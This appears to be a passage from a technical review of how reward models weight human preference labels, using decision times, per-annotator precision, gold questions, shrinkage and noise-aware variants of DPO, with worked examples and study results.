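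This removes the limit on average utility that Gölz and colleagues derived for choices alone. In their λ = 5 example, the small group with a strong preference would take about 40% as long to decide as everyone else.

In simulations, the error of a Bradley–Terry fit levelled off above zero as the sample grew, while the error of the timed estimate kept falling. Echenique and colleagues also used real decision times from 98 people who made 13,793 choices between a smaller reward today and a larger one later. They removed the participants' identities, estimated the average preference from up to 5,000 choices, and compared its direction with the average of choice-only fits for each participant. Both estimates were close to that average in direction, with a cosine similarity of about 0.998 (an angle of roughly 4°) with times and 0.993 to 0.994 (roughly 6.5°) without.

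Participants with higher precision have more weight in the target, which weakens the comparison. The task is also much simpler than judging chatbot answers, since each choice involves only two amounts and a delay.

Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, study a transformer (the type of network behind language models) that reads some labels from a new person and predicts that person's next choice. They prove that with choices alone, the transformer's predictions can remain wrong even after unlimited labels, and they report that adding response times fixes the problem. But their proof covers a single-layer transformer with a simplified attention mechanism. Ordinary logistic regression can recover one person's scaled utilities from enough choices, so the result seems to reflect a limit of that network more than of the labels.

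### ResponseRank on MultiPref

The most direct test on real preference labels comes from *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025), which uses only the order of decision times. The method groups comparisons whose times should be comparable, such as those from one annotator, and ranks them from fastest to slowest. It then trains the reward model to give faster choices larger score gaps, while still scoring the chosen response higher.

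The method adds an artificial item with a fixed gap of zero at the bottom of each ranking. The probability of a ranking is the product of logit choice probabilities, first for choosing the top item from the whole list, then for choosing the next from those remaining, and so on. If a group contains a single comparison, the only choice is between its score gap and zero. The loss then reduces to the usual Bradley–Terry loss, so a developer can mix labels with and without times.

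The method can use any measure of preference strength, so Kaufmann and colleagues compared three on MultiPref. They evaluated the reward models on RewardBench 2, a separate benchmark, across 30 training runs with different data splits.

| Measure of strength | Result on RewardBench 2, compared with Bradley–Terry |
|---|---|
| Recorded time | No useful signal |
| Annotator's stated strength (slight or clear) | +0.6 percentage points, not significant (p = 0.41) |
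| Agreement among the four annotators | +3.0 percentage points |

The researchers ranked times within each annotator and also grouped comparisons by text length, but this did not recover the signal. They suggest that the cause was MultiPref's procedure. Annotators also had to rate the strength of their preference, judge separate qualities such as truthfulness, and justify their answers, and the recorded time included this extra work. A dataset with times for the choice alone might give a different result.

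Stated strength did better than recorded time but added little. It had only two levels, which limits how many comparisons the method can rank, and people may not judge the strength of their own preferences well. Agreement was much more useful. Using it, the method matched the final Bradley–Terry performance with about 30% fewer pairs. But agreement requires four annotators per pair, whereas recording a time takes almost no extra effort. Annotators may also split because they hold strong opposing preferences or because they all find the pair close, and the method ranks both kinds of pair together.

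### Reading, distraction and caution

Even without extra tasks, reading time could hide differences in decision time. At 240 words a minute, the 356-word and 53-word answers about necklaces in MultiPref would together take about 100 seconds to read. If a close pair takes ten seconds longer to decide than a clear one, 40 more words of text would add as much to the total time.

The estimators need decision time alone, so researchers have to subtract the time spent reading. Li and colleagues assume a constant, known reading time for each person, although their results changed little when the constant was unknown. Sawarni and colleagues report that small errors in the assumed reading time have only a second-order effect on their loss. Echenique and colleagues show that even a constant delay makes their original barrier estimate grow without limit. They instead combine L(s), L(4s) and L(9s) to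 recover both the barrier and the delay, but leave varying delays for later work.

Echenique and colleagues suggest accounting for text length by adding a feature to the drift. This seems a poor fit for reading time, because such a feature pushes the choice towards one response, whereas a long text delays the choice whichever response the annotator chooses. Measuring reading time separately, perhaps by asking annotators to reveal the choice buttons when they finish reading, would avoid the problem but could change how they decide.

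When people differ in speed, using their decision times can make predictions less accurate than ignoring them. In one simulation, Kaufmann and colleagues generated choices and times from the drift-diffusion model, then multiplied the times by a factor that varied widely between groups. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the choices alone predicted 76.3% of new choices correctly. ResponseRank, which also uses the times, predicted only 69.9% correctly when it ranked all the times together. When it ranked them within each group, it reached 77.7%, a small gain over using no times.

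Distraction produces very long decision times, which can badly distort an average. If one annotator in 20 leaves for ten minutes, the group's mean time rises by 30 seconds. ResponseRank limits this distortion by using only the order of the times, and Sawarni and colleagues cap very long times in part of their analysis. Echenique and colleagues give slow choices almost no weight, so one long break can't dominate the result, but their method then treats a distracted person's strong preference as near-indifference.

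Differences in caution are harder to correct. The table shows three people with the same utility gap of 0.5 but different barriers. Times are in minutes.

| Barrier a | Chance of choosing the better response | Mean decision time | (2P − 1) / mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% | 2 seconds | 2.5 |
| 1 | 73% | 55 seconds | 0.5 |
| 2 | 88% | 183 seconds | 0.25 |

The most cautious person seems to have the largest gap when judged by choices alone, but the least cautious person seems to when judged by the ratio of choice to time. A researcher could infer each person's barrier from repeated choices, but not from a single anonymous label.

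Echenique and colleagues prove that when barriers vary, their basic barrier estimate converges to the lowest barrier in the pool. With enough data, a small group of careless clickers could therefore determine the estimate for everyone. If the estimate fell to 0.2, a choice made in 12 seconds would get a weight of almost zero, and the average preference would depend almost entirely on the fastest clickers. Echenique and colleagues recommend estimating a separate barrier for each known group, such as annotators who share a task or an interface. This works if caution is similar within each group, but it doesn't help when careful and careless people do the same job.

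## Estimating each annotator's precision to combine labels

A developer combining labels from careful and careless annotators would like to give the careful ones more weight. If annotators agree on which response is better and differ only in precision, the logit choice rule determines how much each label should count.

### The weighted vote

Suppose several annotators compare responses A and B. They share a utility gap of known size g, but the developer doesn't know which response is better and considers both possibilities equally likely. If A is better, an annotator with precision λₖ chooses A with probability σ(λₖg) . If B is better, the same annotator chooses A with probability σ(−λₖg). A label for A therefore multiplies the odds that A is better by

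σ(λₖg) / σ(−λₖg) = exp(λₖg)

Each label for A from annotator k adds λₖg to the log odds that A is better, and each label for B subtracts λₖg. If annotators make errors independently, the developer can add up these amounts.

Suppose the gap is 1, an annotator with λ = 2 chooses A, and two annotators with λ = 0.5 choose B. The log odds are 2 − 0.5 − 0.5 = 1, so A is better with probability 73%, although a majority vote would pick B. If these three people label many pairs with a gap of 1, the weighted vote picks the better response 88% of the time and the majority vote 80%. The two less precise annotators can't change the winner, but they affect the confidence, which rises to 95% if both agree with the precise annotator. Five annotators with λ = 0.5 would outvote the precise one if they all chose the other response.

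The gap multiplies the whole sum, so it changes the confidence but not the winner. With a gap of 0.2, the same three labels would still favour A, but with only 55% confidence. The developer can pick the winner without knowing the size of the gap, as long as a gap in either direction was equally likely beforehand. Picking the winner requires only the ratios between the annotators' precisions, which helps because the absolute level of λ can't be estimated from labels alone.

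Precision matters even more for estimating the size of a small gap. On a close pair, the information in a label is proportional to λ², so one label at λ = 2 carries as much information as 16 labels at λ = 0.5. On a very clear pair, the less precise annotator's label is more informative, because the more precise annotator's choice is nearly certain and barely helps distinguish a large gap from a larger one. At a gap of 4, the label at λ = 0.5 carries about 20 times as much information as the label at λ = 2.

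### Fitting scores and precisions together

In practice the developer knows neither the gaps nor the precisions, and has to estimate both from the same labels. If annotator k chose a response with score r(w) over one with score r(l), the label contributes

log σ(λₖ[r(w) − r(l)])

to the log-likelihood. Because λₖ multiplies the unknown scores, the total can have several peaks, unlike the log-likelihood of the Bradley–Terry model. A common approach is to alternate between the two sets of unknowns:

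1. Set every λ to 1 and fit the scores, as in an ordinary Bradley–Terry model.
2. Hold the scores fixed and fit each annotator's λ by logistic regression of their labels on the score gaps, with no intercept.
3. Hold the precisions fixed and refit the scores, multiplying each score gap by the annotator's λ.
4. Shift the scores to average zero and divide them by a constant to give them a fixed spread. Multiply every λ by the same constant.
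5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until the estimates settle.

For step 2, suppose an annotator judges 100 pairs, each with a score gap of 1. If they choose the higher-scoring response 73 times, their λ is log(73/27), or about 1. With 88 such choices it would be about 2, with 50 it would be 0, and with 27 it would be about −1. A negative λ means the annotator usually picks the lower-scoring response.

Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, replace the regressions with simpler formulas. For each label, let d be the winner's score minus the loser's, and let x be d times the annotator's current λ. Their method gives the label a weight κ = tanh(x/2)/(2x), and updates the annotator's λ to

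sum of d / (2 × sum of κd²)

For the annotator with 73 choices out of 100, a starting value of 0.5 becomes 0.94 after one update and 0.99 after two. With the weights and precisions fixed, the scores are found by solving a system of linear equations. Shejole and colleagues prove that the likelihood never falls from one round to the next, but this doesn't guarantee that the method finds the best fit.

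Even after centring and rescaling, reversing the sign of every score and every λ leaves the likelihood unchanged, because their products stay the same. The labels therefore can't distinguish a crowd that reliably picks good responses from one that reliably picks bad ones. When Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) fitted Chatbot Arena votes in *am-ELO* without constraining the signs, five random starting points led to one ranking twice and its exact reverse three times. They solved this by requiring the precisions to sum to 1, which assumes that most annotators are reliable. Starting with every λ at 1 usually has a similar effect, because the first set of scores then follows the majority.

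The labels also have to connect the annotators to each other. If one person only compares A with B and another only compares C with D, each person's λ is confounded with a different gap, so nobody can tell which person is more precise. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, prove that two conditions are enough to determine the scores and precisions, up to a shift in the scores, a common scale and the overall sign:

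- chains of comparisons connect all the items, ignoring annotators with λ = 0;
- chains of annotators who judged the same pair connect all the annotators with nonzero λ, where the items in each shared pair differ in value.

Two annotators don't always need to label the same pairs for their precision to be compared. Suppose one annotator has log odds of 1 for A over B and 3 for A over C. By the product rule, their log odds for B over C would be 2. If a second annotator compares only B with C and has log odds of 0.5 for B, the second is a quarter as precise as the first, assuming both value the responses the same way.

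In datasets with one label per pair and no shared responses, annotators can be compared only through the reward model. A person's fitted λ then depends on how well the model generalises from other people's pairs, and an annotator who gets unusual prompts may look imprecise because the model scores those responses inaccurately.

### Scaling precision or flipping labels

Chen, Bennett and colleagues (2013), in *Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting*, proposed an earlier joint method called Crowd-BT. Instead of scaling the utility gap, it assumes that annotator k gives an ordinary Bradley–Terry answer with probability η and reverses it otherwise:

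P(A over B) = ησ(gap) + (1 − η)σ(−gap)

An annotator with η = 1 follows the Bradley–Terry model, one with η = 0.5 chooses at random, and one with η = 0 always reverses their answer. The table compares two annotators with the same error rate at a gap of 1.

| Utility gap | Error rate, scaled precision (λ = 0.5) | Error rate, label flips (η = 0.765) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 44% | 44% |
| 1 | 38% | 38% |
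| 2 | 27% | 30% |
| 4 | 12% | 24% |
| 8 | 2% | 24% |

Flips, like trembles, happen even on clear pairs, so they limit how much a label can count. Under the flip model, one label from this annotator never adds more than log(0.765/0.235), or 1.2, to the log odds, however large the gap. Under the precision model, it adds 2 at a gap of 4 and 4 at a gap of 8. A developer who scales precision to account for annotators who occasionally hit the wrong key will therefore trust their labels too much on clear pairs.

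Chen and colleagues tested Crowd-BT on real crowd workers. They asked 624 people which of two texts was harder to read and collected 12,728 comparisons of 491 documents with known reading levels. With the same regularisation for every method, Chen and colleagues report these shares of document pairs in the right order:

- 66.9% for Bradley–Terry scores fitted to the majority verdict on each pair;
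- 68.2% for ordinary Bradley–Terry scores;
- 68.6% for a model that gives each annotator their own noise variance, which is close to scaling precision;
- 69.8% for Crowd-BT.

The advantage over ordinary scores is small, perhaps because most of the workers were good and each judged only about 20 pairs on average. The flip model may have done better than the variance model because the researchers chose documents at random, which would produce many clear pairs. Reading difficulty is also more objective than preference, so a worker who disagreed with everyone else was more likely to be wrong.

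The researchers also simulated a crowd whose average member was right only a third of the time. When they initialized Crowd-BT with every annotator rated as reliable, it ordered only 11% of pairs correctly, so its ranking was nearly the reverse of the true one. It ordered 90% correctly when they instead based each annotator's initial rating on their accuracy on just five pairs with known answers.

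### Votes, simulated experts and ratings

Like the alternating procedure above, am-ELO scales precision, but it updates scores and precisions together by gradient descent. Liu, Li and colleagues tested it on Arena votes from April to June 2023, keeping only voters with at least 50 votes. This left 42 real voters, 20 chatbots and 4,321 votes. The baseline was the same model with one precision for everyone.

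Giving each voter a separate λ reduced the mean squared error of predicted votes by about 2%, from 0.1234 to 0.1208. The probability that the model ranked a random win above a random loss rose from 75.0% to 75.8%, a gain about as large as the reported spread of either figure (0.7 percentage points). This is weak evidence that precision differs between real voters, and the test covered only unusually active voters.

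When the researchers altered the votes of up to half the voters to make them unreliable, the method preserved the original ranking much better than the baseline did. It also identified most of the altered voters, with an F1 score (which penalises both misses and false alarms) of around 90%. But the alterations were easier to spot than ordinary carelessness. Even in the "random" condition, every win became a tie or a loss, so the altered votes never agreed with the originals. Someone who really clicked at random would agree about half the time and have a λ near zero. With 100 votes at a gap of 1, chance alone could put that person's estimated λ anywhere from −0.4 to 0.4.

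Hosseini and colleagues use negative precision deliberately. Their method trains a shared reward model and gives each expert a trust value between −1 and 1, which multiplies the reward gap as λ does. A positive value keeps the expert's labels as given, a value near zero gives them little weight, and a negative value reverses them. The reward model starts by scoring everything zero, so its first update follows the majority. In simulations with three reliable experts and one who reversed every preference, starting from zero led to the right ranking in all 200 runs, compared with 36% of runs from a large random start. With one reliable expert and three who reversed every preference, starting from zero always led to the wrong ranking.

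They then trained simulated robots, again with simulated experts. Four experts each judged their own pairs of robot movements, and one had λ = −1. On a task in which a robot arm sweeps an object into a hole, the method succeeded about 85% of the time. PEBBLE, a standard method that trusts all labels equally, stayed near zero, and RIME, which filters suspicious labels, succeeded about half as often as the new method. When the fourth expert chose at random instead, all the methods learned the task and the differences were smaller.

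A consistently reversed expert is useful to this method because their labels contain as much information as a reliable expert's. In one comparison on a walking task with 500 labels, replacing a random expert with a reversed one roughly doubled the robot's final reward, from 263 to 533. On the same task, the method outperformed a version that used flip rates in place of trust values. This result is little evidence about which noise model is right, because the simulated experts all had λ = 1, 0 or −1, and flip rates of 0, 50% and 100% describe such experts exactly. The difference must come from how the two versions were trained.

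Methods that estimate λ separately for each person also need some protection against small samples. An annotator who agrees with the scores on 20 pairs out of 20 would get an infinite λ. Shrinkage avoids this by mixing a person's own estimate with the average for the whole pool:

shrunk estimate = ω × own estimate + (1 − ω) × pool average

Here ω = τ²/(τ² + V), where τ² is the variance of the true λ values across annotators and V is the sampling variance of this annotator's estimate. Suppose an annotator agrees with the scores on 18 of 20 pairs, each with a gap of 1. The estimate of λ from their labels alone is 2.2, with a sampling variance of about 0.56. If the pool has an average λ of 1 and τ² is 0.25, then ω is 0.31 and the shrunk estimate is 1.4. With 180 agreements out of 200, the shrunk estimate would be 2.0.

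*PEBS* (Raj, 2026) applied shrinkage to the 0–100 ratings of 1,394 real participants in PRISM. For each person, it fitted an offset and a slope that convert a reward model's output into that person's rating, then shrank both towards the pooled values. The typical error in predicting held-out ratings was 23.3 points, 8.6% lower (95% interval 7.6% to 9.4%) than the 25.5 points with a shared offset and slope. Separate fits without shrinkage gave an error of 23.7 points.

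Most of this gain came from shrinking the offsets, which capture how generous each person is, not how precise. Shrinking only the offsets reduced the error by 7.5%, while shrinking only the slopes reduced it by 0.7%. A slope also differs from λ. Someone who spreads their ratings over a wider range has a larger slope, but if their rating noise grows in proportion, their choices are no more precise. The share of pairs that the model ordered correctly stayed at 68.3%, because an offset and a positive slope can't change the order of two responses. Raj did not add unreliable raters for this test, so it shows how well shrinkage handles real differences between people, not how well it detects careless raters.

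### Gold questions as an outside anchor

All these methods judge annotators against scores that come from the same labels. Gold questions, whose answers the developer already knows, provide an outside standard. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes two models of annotators for this purpose: the careful-or-random model behind self-consistency monitoring, and the logit choice rule with a separate precision for each person, ranging from 0 (random answers) to 1 (full commitment).

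If the developer also knows the utility gaps on the gold questions, λ is the only unknown in the logit model, so step 2 of the alternating procedure is enough to estimate it, and the sign ambiguity disappears. A question gives the most information about λ when λ times its gap is about 2.4, where the annotator answers correctly 92% of the time. For an annotator with λ = 1, about 57 such questions would give an estimate with a standard error of 0.2. Very easy questions are less useful for estimating λ. At a gap of 4, annotators with λ = 1 and λ = 2 would both get nearly all of 50 questions right, although someone choosing at random would still be easy to identify.

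Liu, Cai and colleagues recommend questions that have very certain answers and look like ordinary labelling tasks. A developer can find them by running a reward model on the unlabelled pairs and selecting those whose winner it predicts most confidently. On most of the six datasets the researchers checked, the model's predictions matched human labels for over 90% of the pairs in the most confident tenth.

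They tested the idea on 90 real annotators recruited through Prolific. Some saw gold questions chosen in this way, and others saw questions with an explicit instruction, such as to select the first option. The researchers then compared how accurately annotators who passed every check and those who made at least one error answered the ordinary questions. The difference was larger with the gold questions, so these were better at separating good annotators from bad ones. Passing an instructed check mainly requires noticing the instruction, which someone can do without comparing responses. Allowing no errors is strict, however, because an annotator who answers 98% of gold questions correctly has a 33% chance of making at least one mistake in 20.

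Paying a bonus for passing makes the test less reliable, because annotators can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. Liu, Cai and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the variance of the pass decision then shrinks only in proportion to 1/√(n log n), where n is the number of questions. Going from 25 questions to 100 would reduce the variance by a factor of about 2.4. If effort were fixed and safely above the threshold, the variance would fall exponentially with n.

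### Unusual but steady tastes

The weighted vote assumes that everyone would choose the same response if they made no errors. When tastes differ, a fitted λ measures agreement with the majority as well as precision. Liu, Li and colleagues prove that, if two annotators judge the same pairs, the one whose labels agree more with the overall ranking has the higher fitted λ. They acknowledge that their measure mainly captures this agreement and an annotator's ability to tell responses apart, but suggest that platforms could exclude annotators with a low λ and pay those with a high λ more.

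Suppose the shared scores give every pair a gap of 1. An annotator with λ = 2 also feels a gap of 1 on every pair, but prefers the lower-scored response on half of them. They agree with the scores 88% of the time on one half and 12% on the other, or 50% overall, so their fitted λ is 0, the same as if they had carelessly picked at random. If their tastes differed on only a quarter of the pairs, their fitted λ would still fall from 2 to 0.8. As the annotator loses weight, the scores move closer to the majority's tastes, which can make the annotator agree with them even less and lower their weight again.

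Allowing negative precision makes this worse. Suppose 60% of annotators have a gap of +1 in favour of A, 40% have a gap of −1, everyone has λ = 2, and the two groups disagree in the same way on every pair. An ordinary pooled fit gives A a score advantage of 0.31. A method that allows trust values of −1 can fit the labels perfectly by reversing the minority's choices, and gives A an advantage of 2. The minority's votes for B then count as evidence for A. Hosseini and colleagues call experts with negative trust adversarial, which was accurate in their simulations but would not be for people who simply have different preferences.

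Raj's results suggest that this is a practical concern, since differences between the PRISM raters' slopes came mostly from differences in values and much less from noise in their ratings. Shrinkage also has a drawback for unusual raters, because it pulls people with few ratings furthest towards the average. It made predictions worse for 28% of participants, and Raj recommends checking its effect on minority raters where extreme views matter.

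The table shows how repeated labels and gold questions could help identify four kinds of annotator. The gold questions here have obvious answers on which tastes don't differ, and the length of a response is unrelated to its quality.

| Annotator | Fitted λ | Repeats own answer | Gold questions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, common tastes | 2 | 79% | nearly 100% |
| Careful, differs on half the pairs | 0 | 79% | nearly 100% |
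| Chooses at random | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer response | 0 | nearly 100% | 50% |

Repeated comparisons can distinguish a careful annotator with unusual tastes from one who answers at random. About 30 repeats per person would be enough to misclassify only roughly 5% of each type. Consistency on repeats would be a fairer basis for filtering than the fitted λ, but people who always pick the longer response would also score well. Repeats also don't settle how to use the unusual annotator's labels. Restoring their full weight in a model with a single score per response means averaging conflicting tastes, and this pooling can cause harm.

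Fitting separate scores for each group addresses that problem. If the unusual annotator belongs to a group with similar tastes, they agree with that group's scores 88% of the time and their fitted λ returns to 2. But the developer has to find the group, and demographic information may not help much. Raj examined six personal characteristics and found that only gender was reliably linked to raters' offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation. Forming small groups from the label data is risky too, because a group of random clickers with a few labels each could get scores that fit their clicks by chance. Groups with separate scores also share no utility gaps, so a high λ in one group and a low λ in another could just reflect different scales.

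Gold questions can protect annotators with unusual preferences only if the answers don't depend on taste. A choice between a correct and an incorrect calculation would usually qualify, but a reward model's confidence is not enough to identify such pairs. Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often give large score gaps to pairs on which annotators strongly disagree. A confident prediction may therefore reflect the majority's preference for detailed answers, and an annotator who prefers short ones would fail the gold question. Liu, Cai and colleagues suggest that human experts could screen the questions the reward model selects, which would help if the experts removed matters of taste as well as errors.

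Well-chosen gold questions could also put the groups' separate scores on a common scale. If every group sees the same difference in value between the answers to those questions, the developer can estimate each person's λ from them and hold it fixed while fitting each group's scores. The developer would then no longer give annotators less weight for disagreeing with the majority. But two groups can agree that a correct calculation is better without caring about it equally, and a person's precision may differ between topics.

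## Training experiments that change the noise model

Besides giving some annotators' labels more weight than others', researchers have let precision depend on the kind of feedback, the individual label or the prompt, and some have replaced the logit curve. They usually care more about improving a reward model or language model than about describing people accurately. The largest reported gains come from computer-generated labels, while gains with human labels are smaller and less consistent.

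### Assuming the wrong precision

In *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022), Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues studied what happens when a robot assumes the wrong λ. The robot moved around a grid of coloured squares and had to infer which colours a person liked. It started with 1,000 candidate reward functions and updated their probabilities after each piece of feedback, which could be a demonstration, a comparison of two paths, or a decision about when to stop the robot. It then acted on the probability-weighted average of the candidates.

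In the main experiments, simulated people gave feedback with a known λ. When people were very noisy, a robot that assumed λ = 1 did much worse than one that used the true value, because its assumed λ was too high. When its assumed λ was too low, it did only slightly worse. A robot that estimated λ from 20 pieces of feedback on practice tasks, for which it was given the reward function, did about as well as the one that used the true λ.

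A short proof explains why overestimating λ does more harm. Suppose a person makes a mistake on a pair with utility gap g. The probability that the true reward function assigns to this mistake is

exp(−λg) / (1 + exp(−λg)), which is less than exp(−λg)

A mistaken choice makes the likelihood of the true reward fall exponentially as the assumed λ rises. A correct choice can't offset this, because its probability never exceeds 1, which is only twice that of a coin flip.

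Suppose a person with λ = 1 labels ten pairs, each with a gap of 1, and gets seven right. The table compares the true reward function with one that gives every option the same value.

| Assumed λ | Likelihood of the true reward, relative to "all options are equal" |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 2.2 |
| 3 | 0.08 |
| 10 | about one ten-billionth |

With an assumed λ of 0.1, the robot learns slowly but still leans towards the true reward. Shrinking every reward by the same factor doesn't change which behaviour is best, so a weak lean can be enough. At λ = 10, three ordinary mistakes convince the robot that the person doesn't care. (Ghosal and colleagues also state that the true reward has the highest likelihood at any assumed λ if the person never errs. This is too strong, because a reward function with the same order and larger gaps would fit better.)

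The researchers also simulated people with systematic biases. Fitting λ reduced the damage when people were short-sighted or focused on the most intense moments of an experience, but not when they were too optimistic or pessimistic about what would happen. Even where fitting λ helped, it often did much worse than modeling the actual bias.

The human evidence comes from a study of seven people. Each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions, with slippery controls added to make the demonstrations difficult. Fitting λ helped the robot learn from demonstrations, and helped even more when the robot chose which kind of feedback to request. For comparisons, which are the closest to preference labels, fitting λ made little difference because people answered them almost perfectly.

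These results don't transfer directly to reward models for chatbots. The robot chose from a fixed list of reward functions, so it couldn't compensate for a high λ by shrinking the gaps between rewards. A neural network usually can, although regularisation or a short training run may limit this. Overestimating λ is more dangerous when λ is too high for some labels relative to others.

Later work has mostly let λ vary instead of looking for a better constant. In a 2024 workshop paper, for example, Singhal, Laidlaw and Dragan adjusted λ for the difficulty of a comparison, which they estimated from signals such as clicks, time spent or a model's prediction.

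### Lowering precision for biased labels

*Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) lowers λ for labels that probably reflect a cognitive bias. Its main example is the Linda problem, in which people read about an outspoken philosophy graduate who cares about social justice. Most say she is more likely to be a bank teller active in the feminist movement than a bank teller, which is impossible. A reward model trained on such answers learns the same error.

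The method asks a language model, acting as a judge, for the probability D that a label reflects a bias. It then sets

λ = σ(k(θ − D))

where θ is the value of D at which λ equals 0.5, and k determines how sharply λ changes around that point. Horter and colleagues chose both using validation data with known correct answers. On their larger dataset they used k = 30 and θ = 0.4, so a label with D = 0.3 gets a λ of 0.95 and one with D = 0.5 gets 0.05. This is close to a switch that turns suspicious labels off.

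Suppose three labels favour a biased response and a fourth favours the correct response. With λ = 1 for all four, the biased response's fitted score is 1.1 higher. If λ is 0.05 for the first three labels and 0.95 for the fourth, the correct response's score is 2.5 higher.

The researchers created the labels themselves instead of collecting them from people. They took multiple-choice questions designed to reveal biases, paired each correct answer with a biased one, and marked the biased answer as preferred in a chosen share of the pairs. The table shows how often Mistral-7B, a small language model, answered correctly after training on the larger dataset. Before training, it answered correctly 42.4% of the time.

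| Correct labels to biased labels | λ fixed at 1 | λ set with the judge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| 1 to 3 | 1.8% | 67.6% |
| 1 to 5 | 1.8% | 53.5% |

With three biased labels for each correct one, setting λ to a constant 0.1, 0.5 or 0.9 did no better than setting it to 1, and neither did choosing it at random. We would expect this, because none of these choices gives the correct labels more weight than the biased ones. Accuracy on TruthfulQA, a separate test of truthfulness, was 0.5 percentage points lower with the judge, but the difference was not statistically significant.

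The gains depended heavily on the judge's accuracy. For 21 types of bias, the judge identified the biased response more than 85% of the time, and training with its scores raised accuracy by more than 80 percentage points over training with λ = 1. For four other types, it was right less than 55% of the time, and the gain was at most one point. The researchers also corrected the judge's scores, using 20 annotated examples of each type to find and reverse those that tended to be backwards.

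The method is better described as a way of weighting labels than as a quantal response model. The judge rates the response the annotator chose, so λ depends on the choice. In the four-label example, the logit rule gives the correct response a 91% chance of being chosen under its λ and the biased response a 47% chance under its own. These add up to 138%, so they can't be one annotator's choice probabilities. Making λ depend only on the question avoids this problem, but accuracy on a smaller dataset was then 9.4%, compared with 9.9% for λ = 1 and 54.6% when λ depended on the chosen response.

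The improvement therefore comes from the judge's opinion about which answer is biased. The experiment doesn't compare the method with deleting the labels the judge flags, which might work about as well. With real annotators, the judge could also mistake an unusual preference for a bias. Horter and colleagues acknowledge a risk of paternalism, but argue that they override people's choices only where psychologists have established that people choose less rationally.

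### Giving sensitivity a distribution

MixDPO doesn't try to decide which labels are unreliable. Imai, Heydari and colleagues (2026), in *MixDPO*, assume that each label comes with its own random sensitivity, and adapt DPO to average over the possible values:

loss = −log (average of σ(s × d) over the distribution of s)

Here s is the sensitivity, and d is how much training has raised the log probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. In ordinary DPO, s is a constant β that weights closeness to the starting model. If annotators' precision λ varies, s is βλ. The labels determine only this product, so they can't show whether variation in s comes from β or λ.

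Imai and colleagues use either a log-normal or a gamma distribution for s and learn its shape during training. Their initial log-normal distribution has a spread of 0.6 on the log scale. If a response leads by 1 when s is at its median, this spread lowers the error rate only slightly, from 27% to 26%. If it leads by 4, the error rate rises from 1.8% to 4.6%. A label that contradicts the lead of 4 then gives a loss of 3.1 instead of 4.0, so careless labels on easy pairs affect the scores less.

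The researchers trained two small models, Pythia-2.8B and Llama-3.2-1B, on human preference labels from PRISM, the English part of the cross-cultural dataset Community Alignment, and Anthropic's HH dataset of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. GPT-4-Turbo then compared each trained model's answers with those of the same model before preference training. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answers.

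| Dataset and model | DPO | MixDPO, log-normal | MixDPO, gamma |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM, Pythia | 51.1% | 59.6% | 62.3% |
| PRISM, Llama | 65.0% | 67.6% | 67.9% |
| Community Alignment, Pythia | 35.9% | 41.2% | 47.6% |
| Community Alignment, Llama | 70.7% | 70.8% | 67.5% |
| HH, Pythia | 69.3% | 71.7% | 58.2% |
| HH, Llama | 71.6% | 73.8% | 54.9% |

The abstract of *MixDPO* reports a gain of 11.2 percentage points, the gamma result in the first row. The appendix gives different win rates for the same settings, 58.7% for DPO and 64.0% for the gamma version, a gain of only 5.3 points. The gamma version also did much worse than DPO on HH, where Imai and colleagues expected it to behave like DPO because the annotators were more alike.

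Another measure, computed on held-out human labels from PRISM, was how much more probable the trained model made the responses that people preferred. Both versions of MixDPO increased this margin for demographic groups of all sizes. A larger margin doesn't necessarily mean better predictions. If the average s falls during training, the model has to move the probabilities further to fit the same labels, and this alone can increase the margin.

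Binary labels can't identify the sensitivity behind any one label. They can't identify the average sensitivity either, because only the product of s and d matters. At most they determine the shape of the averaged curve, and only if the model of the responses is right. Imai and colleagues interpret a wide distribution of s as a sign that preference strength varies across a dataset, but opposed tastes on some prompts could also make choices look insensitive there. The loss draws a new s for every label, even when the same person gave several. PRISM has annotator identifiers, so the loss could instead use one s for all of a person's labels, which would help separate differences between people from noise in individual choices.

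### A noise scale for each prompt

Some prompts may produce noisier labels than others. Khorasani and colleagues model this by dividing the utility gap by a noise scale q that depends on the prompt, so λ = 1/q. Binary labels again determine only the ratio of the gap to q.

Their solution uses annotators' statements about how much better one response is. Each level of strength corresponds to a fixed margin, and the training loss depends on

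(score gap − margin) / q

The margins can identify q only if they are inconsistent with one another. Suppose A should beat B by 1, B should beat C by 1, and A should beat C by 3. Adding the expressions for the first two pairs and subtracting the one for A and C cancels the unknown score gaps and leaves (3 − 1 − 1)/q, or 1/q. If the margin for A and C were 2, the margins would cancel too, and q could take any value. Khorasani and colleagues prove the general condition, which is that no set of fixed numbers, one per response, can reproduce all the margins as differences.

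This proof assumes that the value of the whole expression is known for each pair, whereas a dataset contains only choices and stated strengths. Most prompts in their training data also have only one pair of responses. They therefore train five preliminary models, each on four fifths of the prompts, and measure how far each model's score gaps are from the margins on the remaining fifth. They then train a small network to predict q from the prompt, keeping its predictions between 0.5 and 2.

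The fitted q may reflect errors in the preliminary models as well as human noise. The paper shows that prompts whose responses vary more in length can get a larger q even when the annotations are equally noisy. Two prompts that are the same distance from their margins can also get different fitted values of q.

The researchers trained models on human labels from HelpSteer3 and used a separate reward model to compare their answers with those of models trained with ordinary DPO. Their best version also divides each response's log probability by its length. With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, this version won 68.0% of 400 comparisons and 65.3% of another 800. When they trained it with the prompt scale q fixed at 1, it won 62.0% and 56.6%, so learning q seems to have added 6 to 9 percentage points.

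Without the length correction, learning q added only about one point on the same 8-billion-parameter model. The results also come from a single random seed. In the same study, the log-normal version of MixDPO showed no gain over DPO, winning 50.0% and 48.1% of comparisons with the larger model.

### When the order is enough

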